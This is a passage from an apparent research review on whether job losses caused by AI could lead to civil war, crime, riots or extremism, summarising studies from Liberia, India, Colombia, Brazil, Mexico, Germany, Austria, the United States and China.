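Their findings are compatible with the results from Iraq. A fall in a world price can lower wages without any change in security, whereas unemployment in an Iraqi district may rise because the army has just walled it off. Unemployment is also a poor measure of hardship in the countryside, where few people can afford not to work. A coffee picker whose pay halves has a stronger reason to join an armed group, but he is still employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't change. Changes in pay may therefore predict violence better than the unemployment rate does.

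### Paying men not to fight

Studies of whole districts can't show what individual men decided. Blattman and Annan ran a randomised trial with individuals in Liberia (*Can employment reduce lawlessness and rebellion?*, 2014), where the second of two civil wars had ended in 2003. Thousands of former fighters were still mining gold and diamonds illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A charity, Action on Armed Violence, offered some of them three or four months of residential farm training, together with counselling, help moving to a village, and $125 worth of tools and supplies.

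More men wanted places than the charity could take, so places were offered by lottery. The study covered 1,123 men from 138 communities. Of these men, 640 received an offer, and nearly three-quarters of those attended. Fourteen months after the training, men with an offer had moved about 20% of their working hours from illegal activities to farming, and they earned about $12 a month more. Almost none had given up illegal work completely.

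A short war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters came looking for mercenaries. Between 3% and 10% of the men without an offer reported steps such as talking to recruiters or moving to a border town. Men with an offer were about a quarter less likely to take such steps. The war ended before anyone in the study went to fight, so the trial measured only interest in fighting and the first steps towards it.

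The most telling result came from about a third of the men in the programme, who never received their tools because of supply problems. The charity promised them cash instead, which they would miss if they left their village to fight or mine. These men cut back the most on illegal mining and contact with recruiters. In the published version, Blattman and Annan (2016) concluded that illegal and mercenary work responds to small changes in the rewards of peaceful work, especially future rewards, and that training without capital seems to achieve little.

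The programme changed what the men did without making them less aggressive, loosening their ties to former commanders or changing their views on violence and democracy, which supports the opportunity-cost explanation. But mercenaries fight mainly for money, so a better income should sway them more easily than other fighters. Men who believe in a cause might respond much less. All the results also rely on what the men told interviewers, and those who had received help may have wanted to please. The programme cost about $1,275 a man, which would take almost nine years to recover from the extra earnings alone.

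India tried something similar on a much larger scale, with a law that guarantees rural households 100 days of work at the minimum wage. Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, treated the guarantee as a form of insurance. When the monsoon fails, harvests and farm wages fall, and violence used to increase, especially in areas with a Maoist insurgency. Fetzer compared the effect of rainfall on violence before and after the scheme reached each district, and found that the effect disappeared after the scheme arrived, according to his summary in IGC's *Can workfare programmes moderate violence?*.

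The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India through Social Insurance* estimates that conflict fell by 30–50% in districts with the scheme, though the fall took two years to appear. *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?*, a separate study of the same scheme, also finds a large long-run fall in Maoist violence, but overwhelmingly in districts whose local governments were able to run it.

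These studies suggest that governments can make a labour shock less likely to lead to violence by replacing the lost income. They don't show whether that income has to come from a job. The Indian scheme provided both work and pay, so either could explain its effect. In Liberia, the prospect of a cash payment worked, but the men could collect it only if they stayed in their villages. An unconditional payment might have had less effect.

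### Results from many countries

Colombia might be unusual, and researchers may prefer to study places where they expect a striking result. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) searched for every study that used world prices as a natural experiment. They selected 46 studies from 3,346 search results and could convert the estimates from 37 of them to a common scale.

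An estimate of −0.021 means that a price rise of one standard deviation (a typical departure from the average) reduces conflict by about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Because commodity prices can change a lot, the total effect can still be large. Applied to coffee areas in Peru and Colombia, the estimate implies that the 190% rise in coffee prices from 1993 to 1998 reduced attacks by 55%.

Blair and colleagues calculated each average in two ways. One gives the most weight to the most precise studies and describes the effect in the places already studied. The other allows the true effect to differ from place to place, which makes it a better guide to places that haven't been studied.

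| Commodity whose price rises | Average effect in the places studied | Average if effects differ between places |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | −0.021 | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand, such as river diamonds | +0.004 | +0.004 (borderline) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 0.000 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) |
| All types, weighted equally | −0.001 (not significant) | +0.004 (not significant) |

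The first column supports the Colombian pattern. Higher farm prices reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it. These effects roughly cancel out in the overall average, so a small average effect doesn't mean that prices don't matter.

The second column is more relevant to predictions about AI, and its result for farm goods is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Even within farming, the effect of higher prices may depend on how much of the extra money reaches workers. For example, higher banana prices increased violence only where the fruit was grown on large plantations, which need fewer workers per tonne than smallholders do.

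Hand-dug diamonds and gold are a useful test because both forces apply. Digging employs many people, which should discourage fighting, but diamonds and gold are easy to steal, which should encourage it. The small positive estimated effect on conflict suggests that theft matters slightly more than employment. Commercial mines, which are hard to rob, had no detectable effect, though only four estimates cover them.

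### Whether a war begins

Researchers use "conflict" for three outcomes. Onset is the start of a conflict, incidence is whether one is under way in a given year, and intensity is how much fighting there is, usually measured by attacks or deaths. A headline such as "falling wages cause conflict" could refer to any of them. Dube and Vargas measured intensity in a war that was already decades old, and Berman and colleagues measured it in three insurgencies, so neither study can show whether falling wages would start a war in a peaceful country.

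Starting a war takes more than recruits, because somebody also has to found an organisation, find money and weapons, and survive the first confrontation with the state. Once such a group exists, another hundred unemployed men can join it within weeks. Unemployment could therefore intensify existing wars but do almost nothing to start new ones. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman came close to that conclusion in 2014, when they found that price shocks had no effect on new conflicts, even in high-risk countries.

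Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, disputes this using the same data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. The disagreement is about how to combine the prices of a country's exports into one index. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each price by the commodity's recent share of exports and updated the shares every year. Ciccone objects that exports may change because a war is approaching. If farmers abandon their coffee as the country becomes dangerous, the weight on coffee falls and the index changes, even though no world price has changed.

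Ciccone fixed the weights instead. With these weights, a typical rise in farm prices over three years (roughly 20%) lowered the annual risk of a civil war starting by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about 30%. With updated weights, the effect was less than half as large and statistically insignificant. The effect over the whole period was also insignificant when he used only each country's main farm export. His argument for fixed weights is persuasive, but the finding is less robust than the Colombian one.

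Like Collier and Hoeffler, Ciccone counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so a small insurgency that grew past that threshold would count as a new war. Some of the effect could therefore come from lower wages making existing conflicts worse rather than starting new ones.

### Youth bulges

Many people who worry about idle young men rely instead on evidence about the share of young people in a population. Henrik Urdal's *A Clash of Generations?* (2006) compared countries between 1950 and 2000, measuring people aged 15 to 24 as a share of everyone aged 15 and over. Each extra percentage point was associated with a rise of more than 4% in the risk of armed conflict. Where the share was 35%, the risk was about 150% higher than in a country with an age structure typical of the rich world. Omer Yair and Dan Miodownik (2016) later found that the link held for non-ethnic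 wars but not for ethnic ones.

These are correlations between countries, and researchers can't test them by experimentally changing a country's birth rate. Countries with very young populations also tend to be poor, with weak governments and fast-growing cities. Researchers can adjust for the differences they can measure, but a country's age structure changes so slowly that its effects are hard to separate from those of other conditions that last for decades.

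The correlations also can't show that unemployment is the cause. A large young generation might increase conflict because it crowds schools and the job market, or because men in their early twenties are more violent than 50-year-old men. Urdal's measure counts all young people, including women and those with jobs, so it can't show whether the people who fought were unemployed.

Job losses caused by AI would not change a country's age structure, and rich countries are already at the low end of Urdal's scale. Youth bulges are therefore a reason to worry about AI only if joblessness explains why they are dangerous, and the cross-country studies have not settled whether it does.

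### A rich country without an insurgency

The countries Blair and colleagues cover are on average 40% as wealthy as the world as a whole and two-thirds more prone to conflict. Ciccone's sample excludes rich countries. Applying these results to the United States or Germany would therefore mean extrapolating well beyond the evidence.

The most obvious difference is that a paralegal who loses her job in Ohio has no rebel army to join, though she may be just as desperate as a Colombian coffee picker. When coffee prices collapsed, Colombia's two guerrilla armies had some 20,000 fighters between them, and the paramilitaries paid wages. The threshold-wage model estimates how many people are willing to fight at a given wage, and assumes that some group will feed, arm and command them.

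Proportional effects can also be misleading when the starting risk is tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that a rich democracy has a 0.01% chance of civil war in any year. A labour shock that increased this risk by 30% would raise it to 0.013%. AI would have to multiply the risk many times over to make civil war likely, and no study of prices or unemployment has found an effect of that size.

Workers in rich countries also have more to lose. The Liberian trial changed men's behaviour with about 40 cents a day in extra earnings, which shows that mercenary recruiters were competing with very low incomes. Most people in rich countries have unemployment benefits and family savings, which give them a much higher income to fall back on. India's experience suggests that such insurance can prevent a bad year from leading to violence if the government can deliver it. But benefits designed for short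 spells of unemployment might run out if AI kept people out of work for years.

One part of the theory does suggest that AI could be worse than earlier labour shocks, because AI that replaces workers could lower wages and raise the returns on capital together, like a coffee slump and an oil boom in the same year. In the invented economy with 200 fighters, halving wages and doubling the income from capital would give each fighter $12 a day and leave each worker with $4.50, a bigger gap than either change would produce alone.

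But the model only applies if fighters can seize a share of the new wealth, and AI wealth is difficult to steal by force. Paramilitaries could drill into a pipeline and sell the oil the same night, but an armed group that captured a data centre would need specialist staff and a huge supply of electricity to earn anything from it. Tax revenue from AI companies would be easier to capture, but people in a stable democracy can seek a larger share of it by voting, lobbying or striking, all of which take less risk and effort than war.

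The evidence applies more directly to poorer countries that already have insurgencies, including India and the Philippines. Call-centre workers there are unlikely to join an insurgency, but if they lost their jobs and stopped sending money to relatives in the countryside, some of the people insurgents do recruit would become poorer. Nobody has yet measured whether AI is having that effect.

When applied to rich countries, these studies leave out the educated organisers whom Turchin considers most dangerous. Changes in coffee prices can be used to estimate how many poor men will fight for an existing army when their pay falls, but those estimates are very little help in predicting whether a few thousand unemployed lawyers would try to build an army.

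## Does job loss lead to crime, riots or extremism in countries at peace?

Researchers have good evidence that job loss increases crime for gain, such as robbery or drug dealing, at least in Brazil and Mexico. They have much less evidence that it causes riots, and hardly any that it causes organised political violence in a country at peace. These three work differently, though people who warn about AI and unrest often treat them as one. Crime for gain takes only one person who is short of money. A spontaneous riot takes a crowd, which may disperse by morning. Organised political violence takes people who will plan, recruit and keep going for months or years.

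### Crime after mass layoffs in Brazil

*The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence. It matches employment records with criminal prosecutions from 2009 to 2017 and follows men aged 20 to 50 who lost their jobs when a firm dismissed at least a third of its workers within a year. A layoff of that size usually reflects the firm's troubles rather than one worker's conduct. The study compares each man with a worker of the same age, pay band and length of service, in the same state and industry, at a firm without mass layoffs.

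In the year before the layoffs, 52 of every 10,000 dismissed men were prosecuted. Losing their jobs raised the annual number by about 12, or 23%, and the increase had not faded four years later. Court records often omit the defendant's name, and correcting for this roughly doubles both the 52 and the 12. Even with that correction, almost 99% of the men were not prosecuted in any given year.

Prosecutions for robbery rose by 91%, and prosecutions for drug offences rose by more than half. Violent crime rose by 17%. The men also committed more offences that bring in no money, such as traffic violations and failure to obey an order. Britto and colleagues suspect that psychological stress contributed to this, though they did not measure stress directly.

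Job loss had the largest effect on young men and on men who had not been in the job for long. The effect was almost the same at all levels of schooling and pay, so a better education may not reduce it among people who lose their jobs to AI. But the average man in the study had only about ten years of schooling, so the study is a poor guide to how lawyers and programmers would behave.

Britto and colleagues found that men dismissed in larger layoffs were at most slightly more likely to commit crimes than men dismissed in smaller ones. If dismissed colleagues had drawn each other into crime, the difference should have been larger. The men seem to have turned to crime mostly on their own, whereas rioters act together.

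### What unemployment benefits change

Brazilian workers could claim full unemployment benefit only if at least 16 months had passed since the layoff that led to their previous claim. A man dismissed a few days too early got little or nothing, while a similar man dismissed a few days later could get about 80% of his old pay for up to five months. Comparing men dismissed just before and just after the 16-month limit therefore shows the effect of the benefit.

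Eligible men were 21% less likely to face prosecution in the first six months. The reduction was larger among men under 30, at 30%, and the study detected none among older men. Not all eligible men claimed benefits. Among those who gained benefits because of the rule, the estimated reduction was 37%, enough to cancel the entire effect of job loss. The evidence for this is moderate, since a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if benefits had no effect.

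The payments reduced crime only while they lasted. When men used up their benefits, the number caught committing a crime rose by 36%. If AI kept people out of work for longer, a few months of payments might therefore only delay the extra crime.

Britto and colleagues conclude from these results that unemployed men commit more crime mainly because they are short of cash. That would also explain why sons living with a dismissed parent became 18% more likely to be prosecuted, even though their own jobs and pay had not changed. Too much free time is an unlikely reason, because men with benefits took longer to find work than men without them and still committed less crime. Opportunity cost doesn't fit well either, because the benefits gave men no extra reason to obey the law. A man lost his benefit if he found a registered job but kept it if the police arrested him.

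In the Liberian trial, by contrast, men expected a payment that they would lose if they left to fight. The Brazilian result suggests that money can reduce crime without such a condition, at least while people receive it.

Benefits may have a smaller effect on crime in rich countries. Britto and colleagues cite a Danish study that found that benefits had no effect on crime when recipients did not have to train or look for work. But they also cite research from Washington State, where a 10% increase in unemployment benefit reduced reoffending among former prisoners by 5.4% over nine months. Alaska's yearly payments to its residents reduced property crime by 10% but increased incidents involving alcohol and drugs by 8%.

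### Lost factory jobs and drug gangs in Mexico

*The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima, 2018) studied towns that lost factory jobs because Chinese goods were replacing Mexican ones in the American market. The losses depended on what each town happened to make, and violence in the affected towns had followed a similar trend to violence in other towns over the previous 15 years.

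Between 2007 and 2010, a loss of factory jobs equal to about 5% of a municipality's non-farm workforce led to 5.4 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people. The average rate of these killings rose by 15 per 100,000 over the same period. The estimate of 5.4 is imprecise, but Dell and colleagues also found that job losses increased homicides between 1998 and 2003, when violence was falling nationally.

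The effect of job losses on killings depended on whether a drug gang was there to hire people. Job losses had no detectable effect where no gang had been present at the start, but the same loss led to about 30 more killings per 100,000 people where a major trafficking organisation was present. Dell explained in *Turning to cartels* (2019), an article from the American Economic Association, that people who lose their jobs don't start their own criminal businesses, but cartels are already major employers.

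Rival traffickers, rather than the dismissed workers, may have done the killing. Traffickers need many lookouts who know the area and can't easily bring them in from elsewhere. When a factory closes, lookouts become cheaper to hire, so the drug route through the town becomes more profitable and rival gangs fight over it. Cocaine seizures rose in the same places, which supports this explanation, and most of the victims were traffickers killed by other traffickers.

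Over 95% of the victims were men, and about half were under 30, so Dell and colleagues estimated the effect of job losses separately for young men with little schooling and for all other workers. A typical loss among these young men led to about 12 more killings per 100,000, compared with about 5 more for a typical loss among other workers. This only weakly supports the usual concern about young men, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out equal effects. The other workers also included both women and older or better-educated men, so the comparison can't show what happens when women lose their jobs.

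Trade can also increase violence without causing job losses. Hornung, Hidalgo and Selaya, in *NAFTA and Drug-Related Violence in Mexico*, found that drug-related killings rose by 27% along likely smuggling routes after Mexico, the United States and Canada opened their borders to trade in 1994. Changes in workers' opportunity cost did not explain the increase. They propose that open borders made smuggling more profitable, which gave the cartels more to fight over. Their finding does not undermine the study of factory jobs, because Chinese competition did not open any border to cocaine, but it suggests that gang wars can have causes other than cheap labour.

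Even this much violence did not lead to political instability. Drug gangs generally want a route to the border rather than control of the national government. Drug-related killings in the places studied rose from about 6,000 in 2007 to over 20,000 in 2010, yet job losses had no detectable effect on whether the mayor's party lost power. Job losses did make people less likely to describe Mexico as democratic or to believe that politicians improved their lives.

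Dell told the AEA that the link between unemployment and drug violence is much weaker in rich countries, partly because they have unemployment benefits and retraining. The same number of AI job losses would create a greater risk of violence in a city with powerful gangs and few benefits than in a city with neither problem.

### What brings people onto the streets

*Austerity and anarchy*, by Ponticelli and Voth, counts the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the New York Times reported in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. On average, a country had fewer than 1.4 such events in years when government spending rose, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3% of GDP, and about four when it cut spending by 5% or more. Tax increases had little effect.

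Unemployment had no clear effect either. Ponticelli and Voth could include changes in the unemployment rate for the years since 1970. A rise of one percentage point was associated with between 0.01 and 0.05 extra events per 10 million people, depending on the version of the analysis, and none of these estimates was statistically significant. The margin of error allows an effect of about 0.2. The analysis also held economic growth and public spending constant, so it would miss any unrest that unemployment caused by forcing a government to cut its budget.

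That indirect route may be the more important one for AI. If software replaced many well-paid employees, the government would collect less income tax and pay more in benefits. Unless it could close the gap by taxing the profits, it might cut public services, which might cause more unrest than the layoffs did. Ponticelli and Voth estimate that spending cuts increase unrest more than a deeper recession does. If an economy shrinks by 2%, increasing the cut from 1% to 10% of GDP raises the predicted number of events from 0.11 to 0.72 per 10 million people. If the cut stays at 1% but the economy shrinks by 10%, the number rises only to 0.27.

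A bad economy could cause both the cuts and the unrest. To deal with this, Ponticelli and Voth looked at cuts that could be predicted from what neighbouring countries had done the year before. They estimated that a cut of 2.5% of GDP led to 1.7 extra events per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 from the simple correlation. Cuts increase unrest in both estimates, but the tenfold difference leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

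Many of the people who protested against austerity had jobs. French civil servants and utility workers went on strike when Prime Minister Alain Juppé presented his austerity plan to parliament in November 1995. Grievance explains their behaviour better than a low opportunity cost, since strikers give up wages to take part. People also know who made a budget cut and when, and parliament can reverse it. When AI slows hiring, people rarely have such a clear target.

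Cuts mostly increased riots, demonstrations and strikes rather than assassinations and coups, and they did so mainly in full democracies. Governments elsewhere may have banned protests, crushed them or kept them out of the news. A democracy facing AI job losses might therefore see plenty of protest without being close to collapse.

None of this evidence shows the effect on spontaneous riots alone, because the count also includes peaceful gatherings of as few as 100 people. Riots also tend to need a trigger. The 2011 London riots began after police shot a man dead, at a time of high youth unemployment and budget cuts. Unemployment may affect how many people join a riot once it has started, but that is harder to measure than whether people are prosecuted after a layoff.

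### Unemployment and far-right crime in Germany

The fear that unemployment leads to extremism comes largely from the Weimar Republic, but researchers have also tested the link in modern Germany. In *Unemployment and Right-wing Extremist Crime* (2011), Armin Falk, Andreas Kuhn and Josef Zweimüller used monthly police records of far-right offences in each German state. States with higher unemployment had more of these crimes, and differences in unemployment accounted for most of the gap in far-right crime between eastern and western states. The link was stronger for non-violent offences than for violent ones.

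This is some of the best evidence that unemployment increases political crime, but it falls well short of showing that unemployment creates violent movements, because one person can paint a swastika on a wall without belonging to an organisation. We also can't tell from state-level figures whether the offenders were unemployed themselves. Some may have had jobs and feared losing them, or blamed foreigners for their neighbours' unemployment.

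Parents' unemployment may also affect their children. *Does Parental Unemployment Cause Right-Wing Extremism?* (Siedler, 2007) found in three German surveys that young people who had grown up with unemployed parents were more likely to hold far-right views, especially hostility towards foreigners. Like the sons in the Brazilian study, they had not lost a job themselves. Far more people hold such views than act on them, so the surveys are little help in estimating how many of these young people would commit a crime.

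In both German studies, the hostility targeted people who had not caused the unemployment. If job losses from AI had the same effect, people might attack immigrants and leave AI companies alone, and governments would have little reason to respond by changing how AI is developed.

### Graduates without suitable work

Some writers consider jobless graduates more dangerous than jobless labourers, and their main modern example is the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread across the Arab world after a Tunisian fruit vendor set himself on fire in December 2010. *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (Campante and Chor, 2012) argues that decades of rapidly expanding schooling, combined with a weak job market, had made the uprisings more likely. Eight of the 20 countries where schooling increased most between 1980 and 2010 were members of the Arab League. The combination of expanding schooling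 and weak job prospects was most pronounced in the countries that had serious upheaval in the first year.

A companion paper by Campante and Chor, *'The People Want the Fall of the Regime'*, tests the idea more widely, using surveys of individuals and comparisons between countries. Protest was more likely where education had risen without matching economic gains, and leaders there were more likely to lose power. One explanation is that people who can write, argue and organise can use those skills at work or in politics, and they give up less by turning to politics when they have no good job. A commentary from the Economic Research Forum, a network of economists who study the Middle East, puts more weight on grievance. It attributes the uprisings to the gap between what people expected and what they got, rather than to hardship itself.

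Schooling rose gradually over thirty years, so it can't explain why the revolts began when they did. Educated people also generally vote and protest more than others, so the presence of many graduates in a crowd doesn't prove that unemployment brought them there. And Tunisians couldn't remove their president in a fair election, whereas unemployed graduates in a democracy can vote against the government.

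Still, AI's effects so far resemble the Arab example more than they resemble a factory closure. Many young Arabs never got the jobs their education had led them to expect, and the American graduates who now struggle to find a first job are in a similar position. Campante and Chor's work makes it plausible that such people would protest, but gives much less reason to expect them to form armed groups.

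### Elite overproduction

Turchin believes that frustrated graduates have helped to bring down states throughout history. He attributes this to elite overproduction, which means that more people seek positions of wealth and power than a society has to offer. If 110 people compete for 100 such positions, ten are disappointed. If 20 more candidates join them, or if AI eliminates 20 of the positions, the number of disappointed people triples to 30. A fairly small loss of elite jobs could therefore greatly increase the number of frustrated candidates, which is why the theory appeals to people who worry about AI.

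In *Ages of Discord* (2016), Turchin combined this pressure with two others, building on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. In simplified form,

political stress = *M* × *E* × *S*,

where *M* is the readiness of ordinary people to mobilise, *E* is competition within the elite, and *S* is the state's financial distress and loss of public trust. Because the model multiplies the pressures, doubling all three makes the stress eight times as high. AI could increase all of them by lowering wages, eliminating professional jobs and shrinking tax revenue. If AI instead made the state much richer, *S* could fall far enough to offset increases in the other two.

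Turchin is known partly for a forecast he published in the journal Nature in 2010, that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. The United States had mass protests in 2020, and a crowd attacked the Capitol in January 2021. Turchin deserves credit for publishing the forecast in advance, but it was broad and could have come true for reasons outside his theory, including the Covid-19 pandemic and the police killing of George Floyd.

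Turchin's method has deeper problems. By his count, American political violence peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and three peaks are little evidence for a cycle. Many historians also distrust fitting such different events into one pattern. The factors in his model are hard to measure, so he uses proxies, and other reasonable proxies might give different results. For instance, he treats law graduates as a sign of elite competition, though many of them want a secure salary rather than power.

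Another difficulty is that the number of lawyers grew rapidly from 1970 to 2010, but political violence was lower for most of those years than in 1970. Turchin can reply that the pressure builds for decades before it causes a crisis. That may be true, but a theory that allows such long delays is hard to disprove.

The 2025 Small Wars Journal article on AGI and civil war applies the theory to AI, so it has the same problems. Its argument also requires AI to eliminate professional jobs faster than new ones appear. Enough of the displaced professionals would then have to choose violence over lawful politics and find followers willing to take the same risk. The evidence from Brazil, Mexico and Germany supports none of these steps, because it concerns individual offenders and existing gangs.

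Displaced professionals could also sue AI companies, run for office or campaign for a moratorium on data centres. If enough of them did, they could change AI policy without threatening the government.

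## Why have most mass layoffs not brought down governments?

In the early 1930s, many Marxists expected mass unemployment to lead to revolution, while others feared it would leave workers too demoralised to act. To test these views, Otto Bauer, who led Austria's Social Democrats, proposed a study of Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose only factory had closed (Marcus, *Austria*).

### Resignation in Marienthal

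From late 1931, ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in Marienthal, a village where only 80 of the 1,500 inhabitants still had work (Lazarsfeld, 1932, *An unemployed village*). Relief payments came to about a quarter of normal wages. To avoid being treated as reporters, the psychologists handed out clothes, ran a sewing class and held medical consultations.

*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes a community that had withdrawn from politics. Membership of the local Social Democratic Party fell by 33% between 1927 and 1931, though the party charged unemployed members almost nothing. Subscriptions to its main newspaper fell by 60%, despite a special low price. Villagers borrowed half as many books from the workers' library, even after it stopped charging. Only seven of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers were unemployed, and one of the group's officers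 gave up politics when he lost his job.

The Social Democrats' share of the vote hardly changed, from 80% in 1929 to 79% in 1932. The villagers turned some of their anger on each other instead. They reported neighbours to the authorities for working while claiming relief 9 times in 1928–29 and 28 times in 1930–31, and three-quarters of the later reports were unfounded.

Jahoda and colleagues classed 70% of families as resigned, even though the men had plenty of free time and so, judging by opportunity cost, should have been easy to recruit for a protest. Resigned families kept their homes in order but had no plans or hopes. Another 23% were "unbroken" and still looked for work, and 7% were "broken". Lazarsfeld's article put the broken share at 39%, but that is close to the share among a hundred especially needy families, so it is not a reliable estimate for the whole village.

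Resignation also depended on relief. Unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month per person (adjusted for age), resigned families had 30, and broken families had 23. Relief shrank the longer a person was out of work, so Lazarsfeld expected many more people to break down, by which he meant a physical and mental collapse, not an uprising.

The village may have looked more passive than unemployed people generally are, because 60 people had already emigrated, 27 of them under 30. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that the most energetic had left. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2021) traces the study's origins to Austrian Marxism, so the researchers were not neutral. But Marxists would hardly have hoped to find resignation, which makes the result more credible. *Long-term unemployment leads to disengagement and apathy* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes more recent research that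 also links long unemployment to a loss of control and to social withdrawal. That link is a correlation, and people who already feel helpless may take longer to find work.

Resignation among the unemployed did not make Austria stable. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss suspended parliament in 1933 and crushed the Social Democrats in a short civil war in February 1934. Evidence from one village can't explain their defeat, but a labour movement whose members have stopped reading and attending meetings is less able to start a revolution or defend a democracy.

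### Protest without revolution in the United States

American unemployment rose from under half a million around the 1929 crash to 15 million in March 1933, between a quarter and a third of the workforce. Many of the unemployed protested. On 6 March 1930 the Communist Party organised demonstrations across the country, which it claimed drew 1.25 million people. In Detroit, neighbourhood councils of unemployed people blocked evictions so effectively that one landlady rang the council to ask whether she could evict her tenant yet.

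But the movement's active core was only about 100,000 people in 1933, less than 1% of the unemployed, according to Rosenzweig's *Organizing the Unemployed*. The most capable leaders were often the first to find new jobs. Slogans about defending Chinese revolutionaries meant little to people who couldn't pay the rent, so the councils increasingly helped families claim relief. They won concessions that way, but families whose claims succeeded had less reason to want a revolution.

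Most unemployed people never joined a protest or movement. Piven and Cloward's *The unemployed workers' movement* argues that the unemployed endured in silence because they shared the American belief in self-sufficiency and blamed themselves. *Lower Class Insurgency and the Political Process* (1992) used newspaper reports of protests from 1890 to 1940 and found that a change in the political environment was key to widespread protest. Unemployed people seem to protest when they think somebody in power might listen.

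The most dangerous confrontation involved veterans of the First World War. Congress had promised them a bonus payable in 1945, and in 1932 thousands of jobless veterans camped in Washington to demand it immediately. The National Park Service estimates their number at 10,000 to 20,000 in *The 1932 Bonus Army* and at 20,000 or more in *Bonus Expeditionary Forces March on Washington*. The House of Representatives agreed to pay, but the Senate refused. In July, after police shot and killed one or two protesters, soldiers with tanks and tear gas drove the veterans out and burned their camps.

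President Herbert Hoover lost the election in November 1932, mainly because of the economy. The veterans got their bonus in 1936, when Congress overrode President Franklin Roosevelt's veto. The veterans had military experience, a shared identity and a specific promise that Congress could fulfil with a single vote. Few people who lose office jobs to AI would have any of these.

Many Americans were open to radical ideas in the 1930s. In a 1937 poll, 41% supported government ownership of banks. *Roosevelt and the Protest of the 1930s* (Lipset, 1984) gives several reasons why this didn't produce a strong socialist party. Most Americans regarded their political system as legitimate, and because only one candidate could win the presidency, voting for a third party seemed like a waste. Roosevelt also won over the leaders of protest movements and adopted parts of their programmes. The Socialist candidate's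 vote fell from almost 900,000 in 1932 to about 188,000 in 1936.

Roosevelt's New Deal of relief, public works and regulation may also have strengthened loyalty to the state. Caprettini and Voth found in *New Deal, New Patriots* that people who benefited from this spending bought more war bonds and volunteered more in the Second World War. To argue that the aid was the cause, they used differences in spending that came from outside factors such as droughts. But the New Deal can't explain why the political system survived until March 1933, when Roosevelt took office and unemployment was already at its peak. The federal government provided very little relief in those years, though an election was already scheduled.

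### The end of democracy in Germany

Between 1928 and 1932, German unemployment rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million and the Nazi vote rose from under 3% to 37%. But the unemployed were less likely than other Germans to vote for the Nazis.

King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, reached this conclusion using only totals for each area, without surveys of individual voters. Sometimes such totals barely narrow down how a group voted. Suppose the Nazis won 30% of the vote in a district where 20% of voters were unemployed. Every unemployed voter could have backed them, or none. If 80% of voters were unemployed, however, the Nazis must have won between 12.5% and 37.5% of them, because the other voters could have supplied at most 20 of the Nazis' 30 votes per 100 cast. The researchers combined such limits from many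 areas with a statistical model to estimate how each group had voted.

Unemployed people who turned against the government mostly voted for the Communists or, in Protestant areas, the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among what King and colleagues call the working poor. These included shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and domestic workers, whose incomes had collapsed but who were unlikely to become unemployed. The Communists promised welfare to the jobless, while the Nazis defended private property and promised to revive small businesses.

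The estimates are uncertain, and the theory doesn't explain why self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment voted strongly for the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party. If the broader pattern is right, a labour shock can endanger a democracy through the votes of people who still have work. AI might similarly cut the earnings of freelance translators and owners of small design firms without adding them to the unemployment figures.

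Germany's unemployed did not save the republic either. In July 1932 the Communists and Nazis together won more than half the seats in parliament, so the democratic parties could no longer form a majority. Because both the Communists and the Nazis wanted to replace the republic, protest votes were far more dangerous in Germany than in the United States.

Chancellor Heinrich Brüning made matters worse from 1930 to 1932 by using emergency decrees to raise taxes, cut spending and restrict unemployment benefits. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared about a thousand districts and a hundred cities across four elections, and found that the Nazis gained more where austerity was harsher. This held after accounting for local unemployment, and when comparing neighbouring districts on either side of state borders. Each increase of one standard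 deviation in austerity went with a rise of two to five percentage points in the Nazi vote, according to VoxEU's *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis*.

That is a sizeable difference between places, but it doesn't show how many votes the Nazis would have won nationally without austerity. Hitler's rise to office also depended on more than votes. The Nazi share fell to 33% in the November 1932 election, after Brüning's successor had loosened the budget, but President Paul von Hindenburg still appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933. A different decision by a few conservative politicians could have kept him out of office.

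The length of the slump also mattered. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, which compares many countries, found that support for the extreme right depended on longer-run economic conditions, not just on a bad year or two. The voting system affected how well extreme parties did, too.

### China's state-sector layoffs

China's state workforce shrank from about 113 million in 1995 to about 72 million in 2002. Not all of those 41 million people lost their jobs, because some retired and others worked for firms that became private. The official urban unemployment rate stayed near 4%, but it left out laid-off workers who still formally belonged to their old firms. Independent estimates that include them are around 10% or higher.

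Protests multiplied, with police recording 8,700 "mass incidents" in 1993 and 58,000 in 2003, though this count also includes disputes over land and other matters. In March 2002, thousands of workers from several factories in the north-eastern city of Liaoyang marched over unpaid wages, pensions and corruption. The authorities paid part of the money owed, prosecuted a factory manager and imprisoned two of the organisers, for seven and four years.

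This response made it safer for protesters to demand money they were owed locally than to build a movement. Most kept to one factory or one city, and they blamed managers who had stripped their firms of assets. Many appealed to the central government for help against local officials, even though it had ordered the layoffs.

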